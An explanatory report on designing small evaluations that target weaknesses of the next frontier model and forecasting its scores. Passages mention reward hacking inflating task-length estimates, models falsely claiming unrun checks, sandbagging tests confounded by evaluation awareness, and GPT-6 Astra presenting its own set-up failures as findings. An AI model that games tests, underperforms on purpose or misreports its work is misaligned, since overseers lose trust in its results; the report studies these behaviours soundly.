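# Narrow evaluations that anticipate the next frontier model's failures, and how AI developers use the results

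## What a narrow, forward-looking evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A narrow evaluation is a small test of a single capability or kind of behaviour, such as finding the bug in a large program or admitting to a mistake. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some evaluators build narrow evaluations around things that current frontier models do badly, because they expect the next one to share the weakness or to fail in some new way in the same area. They run the test again when that model arrives, and many hope its developer will act on the result.

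Suppose such a test has 50 tasks, called items, and the best model available today solves five, for a score of 10%. The headroom is the gap between that score and the highest score that is still informative, which is often below 100%. If three items have wrong answer keys, a flawless model would score 47, so the headroom is 42 items. The test is saturated once the strongest models score near that maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

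The model's five successes depend partly on its harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control loop around it. With a harness that preserves its notes from one step to the next, the same model might solve eight. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out the best performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can produce, and it is easy to mistake weak elicitation for a weak model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, of models on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the largest budget.

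Contamination and reward hacking can also make scores too high. Contamination means that test items or answers were in the model's training data, or that the model could access them during the test. Reward hacking means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. The nonprofit METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI notes that the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. A few false successes can greatly distort the score on a small test. If a model succeeds five times in all, two leaked answers would make up 40% of its score.

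### Two meanings of "failure"

A forecast that the next model will fail can mean either that it will be unable to do a task or that it will misbehave when it could have avoided doing so. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes the same distinction and defines misalignment as a propensity to use abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

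Suppose a second test puts a model in 50 situations where it could claim to have run a check that it never ran, and it makes the false claim in five. The fraction is the same as on the original test, but the results are hard to forecast for different reasons. On the original test, stronger models will probably solve more of the 45 failed tasks, and the hard part is predicting when. On the second test, even the direction of change is uncertain. A stronger model might fake fewer checks because it can do the work, or more because it is better at noticing that nobody will look. The developer might also train the habit away before release, or reinforce it by accident.

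The two kinds of test also need different mathematics. In the standard model of a capability test, the chance of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency such as risk aversion does not work like this, since a reckless model and a paralysed one both choose badly. They let θ stand for the strength of the tendency and multiply two curves:

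P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The first curve rises at a lower limit b_l, the second falls at an upper limit b_u, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is therefore likely only in the band between the two limits. In one of their illustrations, a model that prefers red has to pick the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the band is much wider. Faked checks need only the falling curve, because no model can fake too few of them and so there is no lower limit.

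Items that test capability should be hard, but items that test propensity should usually be easy, so that a bad answer reflects the model's inclination and not its lack of skill. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their questions easy for this reason. The propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. However, their four traits were mild, including a preference for red over blue, and they deliberately pushed the models towards each extreme. It is an open question whether the method would work on a behaviour that a model has some reason to hide.

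A model that recognises it is being tested may hide a failure. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, the model still answered correctly. But Apollo's reviewers found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of those samples, which makes the correct answers harder to interpret. OpenAI, which describes the case, leaves open how outsiders should test propensities.

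A small test can also miss rare misbehaviour. A model that fakes one check in a thousand would get through 50 independent situations without faking any about 95% of the time, and a clean run of 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test of modest size gives good evidence of safety above a certain rate of harm, but that no fixed test of feasible size does below it. She audited eight existing suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A small test can be enough to establish a capability, since a few genuine successes show that a model can sometimes do the task.

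### Narrow tests and broad suites

The usual alternative to a narrow test is a broad suite of benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale of general ability. A five-point gain on it probably means that a new model is stronger overall, but a developer can't tell from the score what to fix. The main advantage of a small test is that a person can read every failure. On the 50-task test, they may find that 30 of the 45 failures go wrong at the same step.

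A small test like this supports only a narrow conclusion. A score of five out of 50 is evidence about one skill in one harness, and the statistical uncertainty around it runs from roughly 4% to 21%. Small tests are therefore good at detecting large improvements but poor at ranking similar models. If a later model solved 25 tasks, it would clearly be better, but solving eight would not clearly show improvement.

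Small tests are also quicker to build. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, argued on its podcast for "bite-sized" benchmarks that builders release early to see how models do. If a model solves the first hard samples, the team has lost only weeks and can move on. His counterexample is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked on one another at considerable expense. By his account, it lasted about two years before it was really saturated, a period that included the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

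A small test can also be expensive, because long tasks can cancel out the savings from having few of them. If an expert needs 32 hours for each of 50 tasks, two human attempts at every task take 3,200 hours of specialist time, not including the work of writing the tasks.

### Why evaluators aim at the next model

Anthropic introduced a new top model every two or three months between April and September 2026. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) is dated 7 April, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. Anthropic also issued cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but says neither model advanced its frontier. At this pace, an evaluator who spends six months building a test around today's best model will finish after two newer top models have come out.

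Academic papers often test models that are already behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in thousands of papers with the best model publicly available when each paper's tests took place. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the test dates were estimated, however. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the lag is real but its size is uncertain.

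Models can solve much of a benchmark before its release even when it was designed to be very hard. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI set out to make MirrorCode very hard for AI. The benchmark requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and models had solved many of the early tasks before it came out. One of these was a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Burnham still considers such benchmarks useful, because a test that models already pass on release shows how far they have come.

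The broadest evidence on how benchmarks stop distinguishing between leading models comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). They selected 60 widely used text benchmarks from highly cited papers and 61 developer reports. For each benchmark, they calculated R by dividing the gap between the first- and fifth-place models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the study labels high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

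The index measures bunching, and models can bunch anywhere on the scale. If the top five models on the 50-task test solve between two and five items, the index is about 0.82 with the study's default settings. If they solve between 47 and 49, it is about 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues call the first condition stagnation, where models are indistinguishable but far from any real ceiling. Because they use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, their count of nearly half can include both conditions. The count also depends on how much weight the formula gives to test size. Under other weightings, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the same category.

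A forward-looking test ideally starts with models' scores stuck near zero. It cannot rank current models at that point, but it can detect the next model that scores clearly higher.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five, a modest trend that was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests saturated less, partly because the formula assigns them less uncertainty. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and the models really have mastered the task.

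### Who builds the tests, and what a system card contains

Developers build many tests themselves, largely to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Outside organisations that test a developer's models are called third-party evaluators. OpenAI wants them to confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build public trust, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

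Evaluators have their own aims. A commercial builder may want its test to become a standard, as with Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Nonprofits such as METR want evidence about dangerous capabilities that doesn't depend on a developer's claims, but they usually have to accept conditions to get it before release. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Academics mostly look for methods and findings that apply to more than one model. Government institutes need results reliable enough to base policy on, and UK AISI has published recommendations that evaluators provide uncertainty estimates, use realistic set-ups and pay attention to different languages.

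Much of this work ends up in a system card, the document, sometimes several hundred pages long, in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's cards describe the model and its safeguards, then report evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for matching safeguards to risk), alignment tests, and scores on capability benchmarks. They also include overall judgments. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Some of the work in the cards comes from outside the company. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on Vending-Bench, and two days after publication Anthropic revised the card to credit the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for contributing to one of the biology tests.

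Uptake is a developer's use of an outside result, from quoting a score to changing a model. Developers can make mistakes even when they only quote a result. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected the findings it had attributed to Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report.

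## Choosing a weakness to test

Evaluators find candidate weaknesses by looking for tasks that people do easily and models do badly, studying the steps that limit a larger activity, reading transcripts of current models at work, or having a program search for weaknesses. In 2026, Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work.

### Tasks that people find easy

ARC-AGI is the best-known series of tests built on tasks of this kind. François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the first version in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. Its tasks are designed to be easy for ordinary people and hard for current AI. They require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each one is new, so a model gets little help from memorised facts or solutions.

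In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "recolour the largest shape", and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed a game labelled cd82. The screen shows a container of paint and, in the top-left corner, a target pattern. Pressing ACTION3 turns the container, and pressing ACTION5 pours the paint. The player must then work out that the container's position decides where the paint lands and that the aim is to copy the target, which requires turning the container the right way before pouring. Opus had seen the container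 turn by its fourth step and the paint pour by its sixth, but it never put the two together and scored 0%.

The three versions held out against models for very different lengths of time:

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3 preview, December 2024); 96.0% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits (reasoning models) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
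| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5); 0.18% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with another (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Increasing model size alone did little to raise scores on the first version. Scores rose once developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and as of March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on it when they answered without reasoning.

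ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. Its score depends partly on how few actions a model takes, so the early scores below 1% did not mean that models cleared less than 1% of the levels. Opus scored only 0.15% on a game whose first level it had cleared. Before the launch, ARC Prize misjudged which part of the gap between models and people would last. It expected models to remain inefficient, so that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

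Astra's score depended heavily on the choice of harness. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. At the maximum reasoning setting, switching to the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". Astra could evidently work out the games, and most of its failures with the standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning between steps.

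An earlier result hinted at this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026. Its harness kept one growing conversation for each game and could delegate planning to a tested, executable model of the rules. This is weaker evidence than Astra's result because anyone building a harness can study the public games first.

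Roberts and colleagues (2025) went further to make *ZeroBench*, a set of 100 questions about images, hard for models. They removed questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why all 20 models they tested scored 0% at launch. To learn more than a score of zero could show, they also wrote 334 easier subquestions, some of which models answered correctly. An evaluator can use the subquestions to see whether a model misreads a detail in the image or fails to combine details it has read correctly.

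### Steps that an activity cannot do without

A puzzle can expose a real weakness that hardly matters outside the test. To find one that matters more, an evaluator can start from a harmful or valuable activity and look for the step that models can't yet do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, calls tests of such steps "bottleneck assessments".

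Suppose an activity has four independent steps, and a model succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time but at the fourth only 5% of the time. It completes the activity about 3.6% of the time. Perfecting the first three steps would raise that only to 5%, while raising the success rate on the fourth to 50% would raise it to 36%. An evaluator who wants early warning should therefore test the fourth step.

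Troubleshooting is a likely bottleneck in work with dangerous viruses, because written protocols leave out much of what experienced virologists know. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* to measure this skill, using 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Answering questions is easier than making an experiment work, but the result suggests that a supposed bottleneck may already be gone by the time somebody tests for it.

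Models can already write research software and improve a system against a fixed measure, but automating all of AI research would also take new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Agents, which are models that act over many steps, try to find a technique that improves training as much as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. In the first version, the human technique had a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A comparison with one paper can't establish how inventive models are in general, but the low score leaves plenty of room for the next model to improve.

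### Transcripts and automatic search

Two models can get almost the same low score for different reasons, and an evaluator has to read their transcripts to learn those reasons. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. They then looked for patterns across each model's games and across the two models, and checked the findings by hand.

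The most common failure was the one in cd82, where a model notices what an action does but doesn't turn this into a rule for the game. Models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, as when GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout. Sometimes they won without understanding why. In the game ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

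Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, which calls for a test of whether a model abandons a theory when the evidence contradicts it. GPT-5.5 more often named the right idea but didn't commit to it, so a test for that weakness would check whether a model acts on a theory that the evidence supports. The finding about GPT-5.5 is less certain because the model did not return its reasoning in standard runs. ARC Prize instead read transcripts from a separate mode that drew out fuller descriptions of the model's thinking, and having to give those descriptions may have changed how it played.

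Outside evaluators who work with a model before its release, as METR has done with Claude models, can find leads in the same way.

Reading transcripts is slow, and Li and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the search for weak spots with *AutoBencher*. A person specified the qualities of a good test set, such as difficulty and novelty. A language model then proposed topics and wrote questions using reference material that the tested models could not see. It measured how the models did and used the results to propose better topics. Among other gaps, the search found that Gemini Pro, now long out of date, did poorly on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism. One limit of the method is that a search that rewards errors can easily find missing facts, which a developer can probably fix with more training data.

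### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI started with the job of one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, who tried in February 2026 to hand some of his tasks over to AI. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data he supplied, but he found so many stylistic and factual problems that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. In his write-up, he gave AI a 5% chance of managing the task by the end of 2026.

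Epoch then expanded the exercise into a series of tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

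Graders held the models to the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Their rubric listed what the finished work must get right, and a model's score was the share of the list it met. Epoch would be happy to hand a task over to a model that scored 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first, and a manager would have rejected or sent back all of the work.

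*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% for the quality of their finished work, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points in less than a month, so the remaining gap to the employee standard may close soon. But the standard is one organisation's, and with so few tasks, a large change on one or two of them can move the average by several points.

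The faults that recurred in the research tasks are more useful than the averages for choosing what to test next. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for evaluators who want to use them as graders.

GPT-6 Astra made an especially clear mistake in the October round. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

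Epoch dropped basic chart-making, an earlier weakness, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Turning a fault into a narrow test

Astra's mistake is specific enough to test on its own. An evaluator could write 40 items, each containing an experiment's settings, logs and results, and ask the model being tested to state the main finding. In 20 of them, some runs are blank because of a planted flaw in the set-up, such as a token limit that is too low. The other 20 also contain blank runs, but the set-up is sound and the model in the experiment gave up. A model that always attributes the blank runs to the set-up, or never does, would get half the items right.

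Suppose one of the flawed experiments has 1,000 runs, of which 600 gave a correct answer, 180 a wrong one and 220 none. A careless reader would report an accuracy of 60%. Dropping the blank runs gives 77%, but that figure is also unreliable because harder questions, which tend to need longer answers, are more likely to hit the limit and be excluded. To pass the item, the model has to identify the limit as the cause of the blank runs and call for a rerun.

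This test is easier than the original task because it gives the model the logs and asks what they mean, whereas Astra had to design the experiment itself and nobody asked it to interpret the logs. If leading models pass the short version easily, they can diagnose such a flaw when they look for it, but they may not think to look. The next step would be to plant the flaw in a longer task where the model has to find it unprompted.

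### Choosing among candidates

An evaluator who has collected a dozen weaknesses needs to discard most of them. It helps to ask whether each one matters, whether it has a single identifiable cause, whether someone can check success, and whether a small change in training or tools would remove it.

A failure matters if someone would act differently if they knew about it, such as a user who relies on the model's work or a developer deciding which safeguards the model needs. ARC Prize argues that its games matter because agents will also have to deal with unfamiliar websites and internal tools. That is plausible, but success at the games isn't direct evidence of success at office work.

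ARC-AGI-3 deliberately combines exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. A weakness in any of them can cause a low score, so ARC Prize needed replays to distinguish between the possible causes.

An evaluator may have to rule out a weakness that sounds important, such as reusing ideas, because success is hard to check. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Automated graders agreed only weakly with the experts, so an evaluator who let a model judge originality would get an unreliable score. InnovationEval avoids this problem by measuring how much an idea improves training. Evans also found a weakness that is much easier to check. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without prompting, while people did so more freely.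 But a one-line instruction might well fix this, which would make it a poor choice for a lasting test.

Before building the full test, the evaluator can often try a fix to see whether it removes the weakness. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed just a harness that preserved its reasoning, but an evaluator who saw only its standard score of 62.7% might have concluded that the next model would need to reason better about unfamiliar games. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep reporting the standard result, since it wants to compare models under identical conditions and thinks a future general AI should succeed under them. An evaluator who wants to predict the next product's failures should give more weight to results from the harness that its users will have.

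Some kinds of weakness also last longer than others. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 22 of the findings had expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Most of these concerned capability failures, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. The 11 that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned preferences and judgment. For example, the tendency of models to favour their own output when acting as judges grew stronger. This pattern is a reason to prefer testing for faults of judgment over gaps in skill, though statistical forecasts can refine it.

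Mistaking a broken set-up for a finding is a good weakness to test. It matters because other researchers may build on a result that isn't real. The cause is specific, and the evaluator knows the right answer because they planted the flaw. A small change might be enough to remove the failure. The evaluator can easily check this by running the 40 items with and without an instruction to check the set-up before interpreting the results. If the score rises from 30% to 95%, the evaluator should send the developer the instruction and drop the test. If it rises only to 45%, the weakness is worth tracking. The instruction should be general, because one that mentions token limits wouldn't help with a different flaw, such as a duplicated data file.

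Reliance on first attempts probably matters just as much, but it is a poor candidate because the score would combine several causes. A model might stop early because it misjudges its draft, cannot generate an alternative or was never asked to revise. A long conversation might also keep it close to its original approach.

A change in tools could also remove much of the problem. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at very different scores, even with considerably more computing. To address this, he split the agent into parallel copies at regular intervals. Each copy kept the accumulated files but started a fresh conversation, and after a fixed period the agent continued from the highest-scoring copy. On 13 long tasks with equal computing budgets, this raised the average normalised score by 66% relative to a single run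 and by 44.4% relative to the best of several independent runs.

These tasks had a score that the agent could try to improve, which most research plans and articles lack, so the remedy may not work as well on Epoch's tasks. But a developer could adopt the remedy without retraining the model, and a test of first attempts might then show a large improvement that had little to do with the model itself. A narrower test would be more informative. The evaluator could give the model a weak draft and a tool for scoring it, keep the harness fixed, and count how often the model submits the draft without trying anything else.

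## Forecasting which tasks the next model will fail

An evaluator who has picked a weakness still needs to estimate how much of it will remain in the next model. One method places models and tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty. Another relates a model's success on a task to how long the task takes people, and a third compares each task's demands with a profile of the model's abilities. All three are used to forecast capabilities, since forecasts of misbehaviour need different evidence.

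### One scale for models and tests

Most benchmarks distinguish between leading models for only a year or two, so no single one shows a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them together. They assumed that each model has one level of capability, C, that each benchmark has one level of difficulty, D, and that the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

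where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the standard model of single items. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would do little to link the tests together. They used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has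 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach but different units.

The fit did not use release dates, yet the capability of frontier models rose in nearly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). To forecast a score, an evaluator extends that line to the next model's expected release date, subtracts the test's difficulty from the projected capability, multiplies the result by the test's slope and applies σ.

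### A test that starts at 10%

Suppose the best current model solves 5 of 50 tasks, the next frontier model will arrive in four months, and the test has a slope of 5. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

1. A score of 10% is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20 in log-odds.
2. Dividing by the slope puts the current model 0.44 units below the test's difficulty.
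3. Four months of progress adds 0.55 × 4/12, or 0.18 units, which leaves the next model 0.26 units below.
4. Multiplying by the slope gives −1.28, and σ(−1.28) is about 22%.

At twice the pace, the next model gains 0.37 units and the forecast rises to about 41%. If a new frontier model keeps arriving every four months, the forecasts are:

| Pace | Today | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
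| 0.55 units a year | 10% | 22% | 41% | 63% |
| 1.10 units a year | 10% | 41% | 81% | 96% |

A test meant to last one model generation should remain useful at either pace, because the next model would still fail more than half the tasks. At the slower pace, the model after that would score 41%, which is still in the test's most informative range. At the faster pace it would score 81%, and the test would be nearly saturated. An evaluator who thinks the faster pace is possible should start on a replacement as soon as the next model's results come in. The current model has to score below about 14% for the next one to stay below 50% at the faster pace.

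The slope of 5 is an assumption, and a new test offers little data for checking it. The evaluator could estimate the slope by also running an older model. If that model is 0.2 units weaker and solves two of the 50 tasks, its log-odds are −3.18, and dividing the difference of 0.98 by 0.2 gives a slope of 4.9. But if it solved only one task, the slope would be 8.5 and the forecast for the next model would be 34%. If it solved three, the slope would be 2.8 and the forecast 16%.

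The starting score is just as uncertain. Its range of roughly 4% to 21% gives forecasts from 9% to 40%, while the confidence interval for the pace of progress moves the forecast only between 19% and 25%. So unless progress speeds up sharply, the evaluator will probably learn more from adding items and testing older models than from a better estimate of the trend. More items would also help to confirm the forecast afterwards, because a rise from five solved tasks to 11 could still be due to chance.

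### Where the scale goes wrong

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, and in that range a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Models also score near zero at first on a narrow, forward-looking test. If the evaluator overestimates its difficulty, the forecast of the next model's score will be too low.

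A single number also leaves out differences between developers' models. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But evaluators often choose a weakness because the model does worse on it than its general level suggests. Ho and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to extend the trend on the individual benchmark than to use the common scale.

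The trend can also change. As a check, they pretended it was September 2024 and extended the line from there. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just before OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length, and the line slightly underestimated the next year's progress. In the full record, they found a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same search also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Still, the pace may already have nearly doubled once, so the faster row of the table is worth planning for.

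### How long the task takes people

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR collects software tasks, times people on them and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon at 50% success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty.

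Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and β is 0.7. Its success rate is about 80% on two-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks. If horizons double every four months, the next model, released four months later, will have a horizon of 16 hours and an expected success rate of 33% on the 32-hour tasks. An evaluator can use these estimates to choose task lengths. Two-hour tasks would be nearly useless by then, because the expected success rate on them would be 89%.

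This forecast and the one from the common scale are not independent, because a model that is strong on one set of tests will usually be strong on the other. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures on models that had both and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which means it doubles roughly every four months. METR's data suggested a similar speed-up in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be.

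Length is only one reason a task is hard. Early models made mistakes when counting the letters in a word, a task that takes a person seconds, and no time horizon measured on software projects would have predicted those mistakes. The method suits weaknesses that appear as work gets longer, such as losing track of earlier decisions, but it is little help in predicting failures on puzzles that people find easy. METR has also had to correct some of its estimates, and few of its tasks are long enough to test the strongest models.

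### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A third method, ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), breaks a task into separate demands. The ADeLe Team, which published its results in *Nature* in 2026, chose 18 demands in advance, including attention, reasoning, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. Annotators use a rubric for each demand to rate how much of that ability an item requires. The team then runs a model on the rated items and plots its success against the level of each demand, which shows what level the model can handle.

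To forecast a model's result on a new item, the team compares the item's demands with the model's profile. A predictor trained on the model's earlier results estimates the chance of success from all 18 ratings, whereas the other two methods use a simple equation. The team measured how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. On types of task absent from its training data, the predictor scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for the 15 models tested, averaging about 0.80.

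That is good enough to help an evaluator sort draft items before running any, but the ranking doesn't show how many items a model will solve. The newest models in the study, OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, are also far behind the current frontier. The team has called for an updated version.

The larger problem is that the next model has no results yet, so the evaluator has to guess its profile. Suppose an item demands level 4 in reasoning and level 3 in scientific knowledge, and today's model falls short only in reasoning, with level 3 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge. If the next model gains one level in reasoning, it will have a fair chance on this item but will probably still fail one that demands level 6. A gain in knowledge alone would not help with either item. The forecast depends on the guessed profile, but it gives a reason for each expected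 failure that the evaluator can check later.

The ADeLe Team argues that scales like the one by Ho and colleagues have a more basic flaw. Such a scale is built from differences between existing models, so it can't detect an ability that nearly all of them lack. It also shifts whenever new models and benchmarks are added to the data. The objection matters here because a forward-looking test often targets a weakness that all current models share. The scale would show that such a test is difficult, but not whether ordinary progress will solve it or a specific new ability has to appear first. ADeLe's list would catch the missing ability only if one of its 18 demands described it.

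### How well people have predicted benchmark scores

People can take account of things that the formulas leave out, such as a developer training hard for a particular benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the largest recent attempt, a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
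|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
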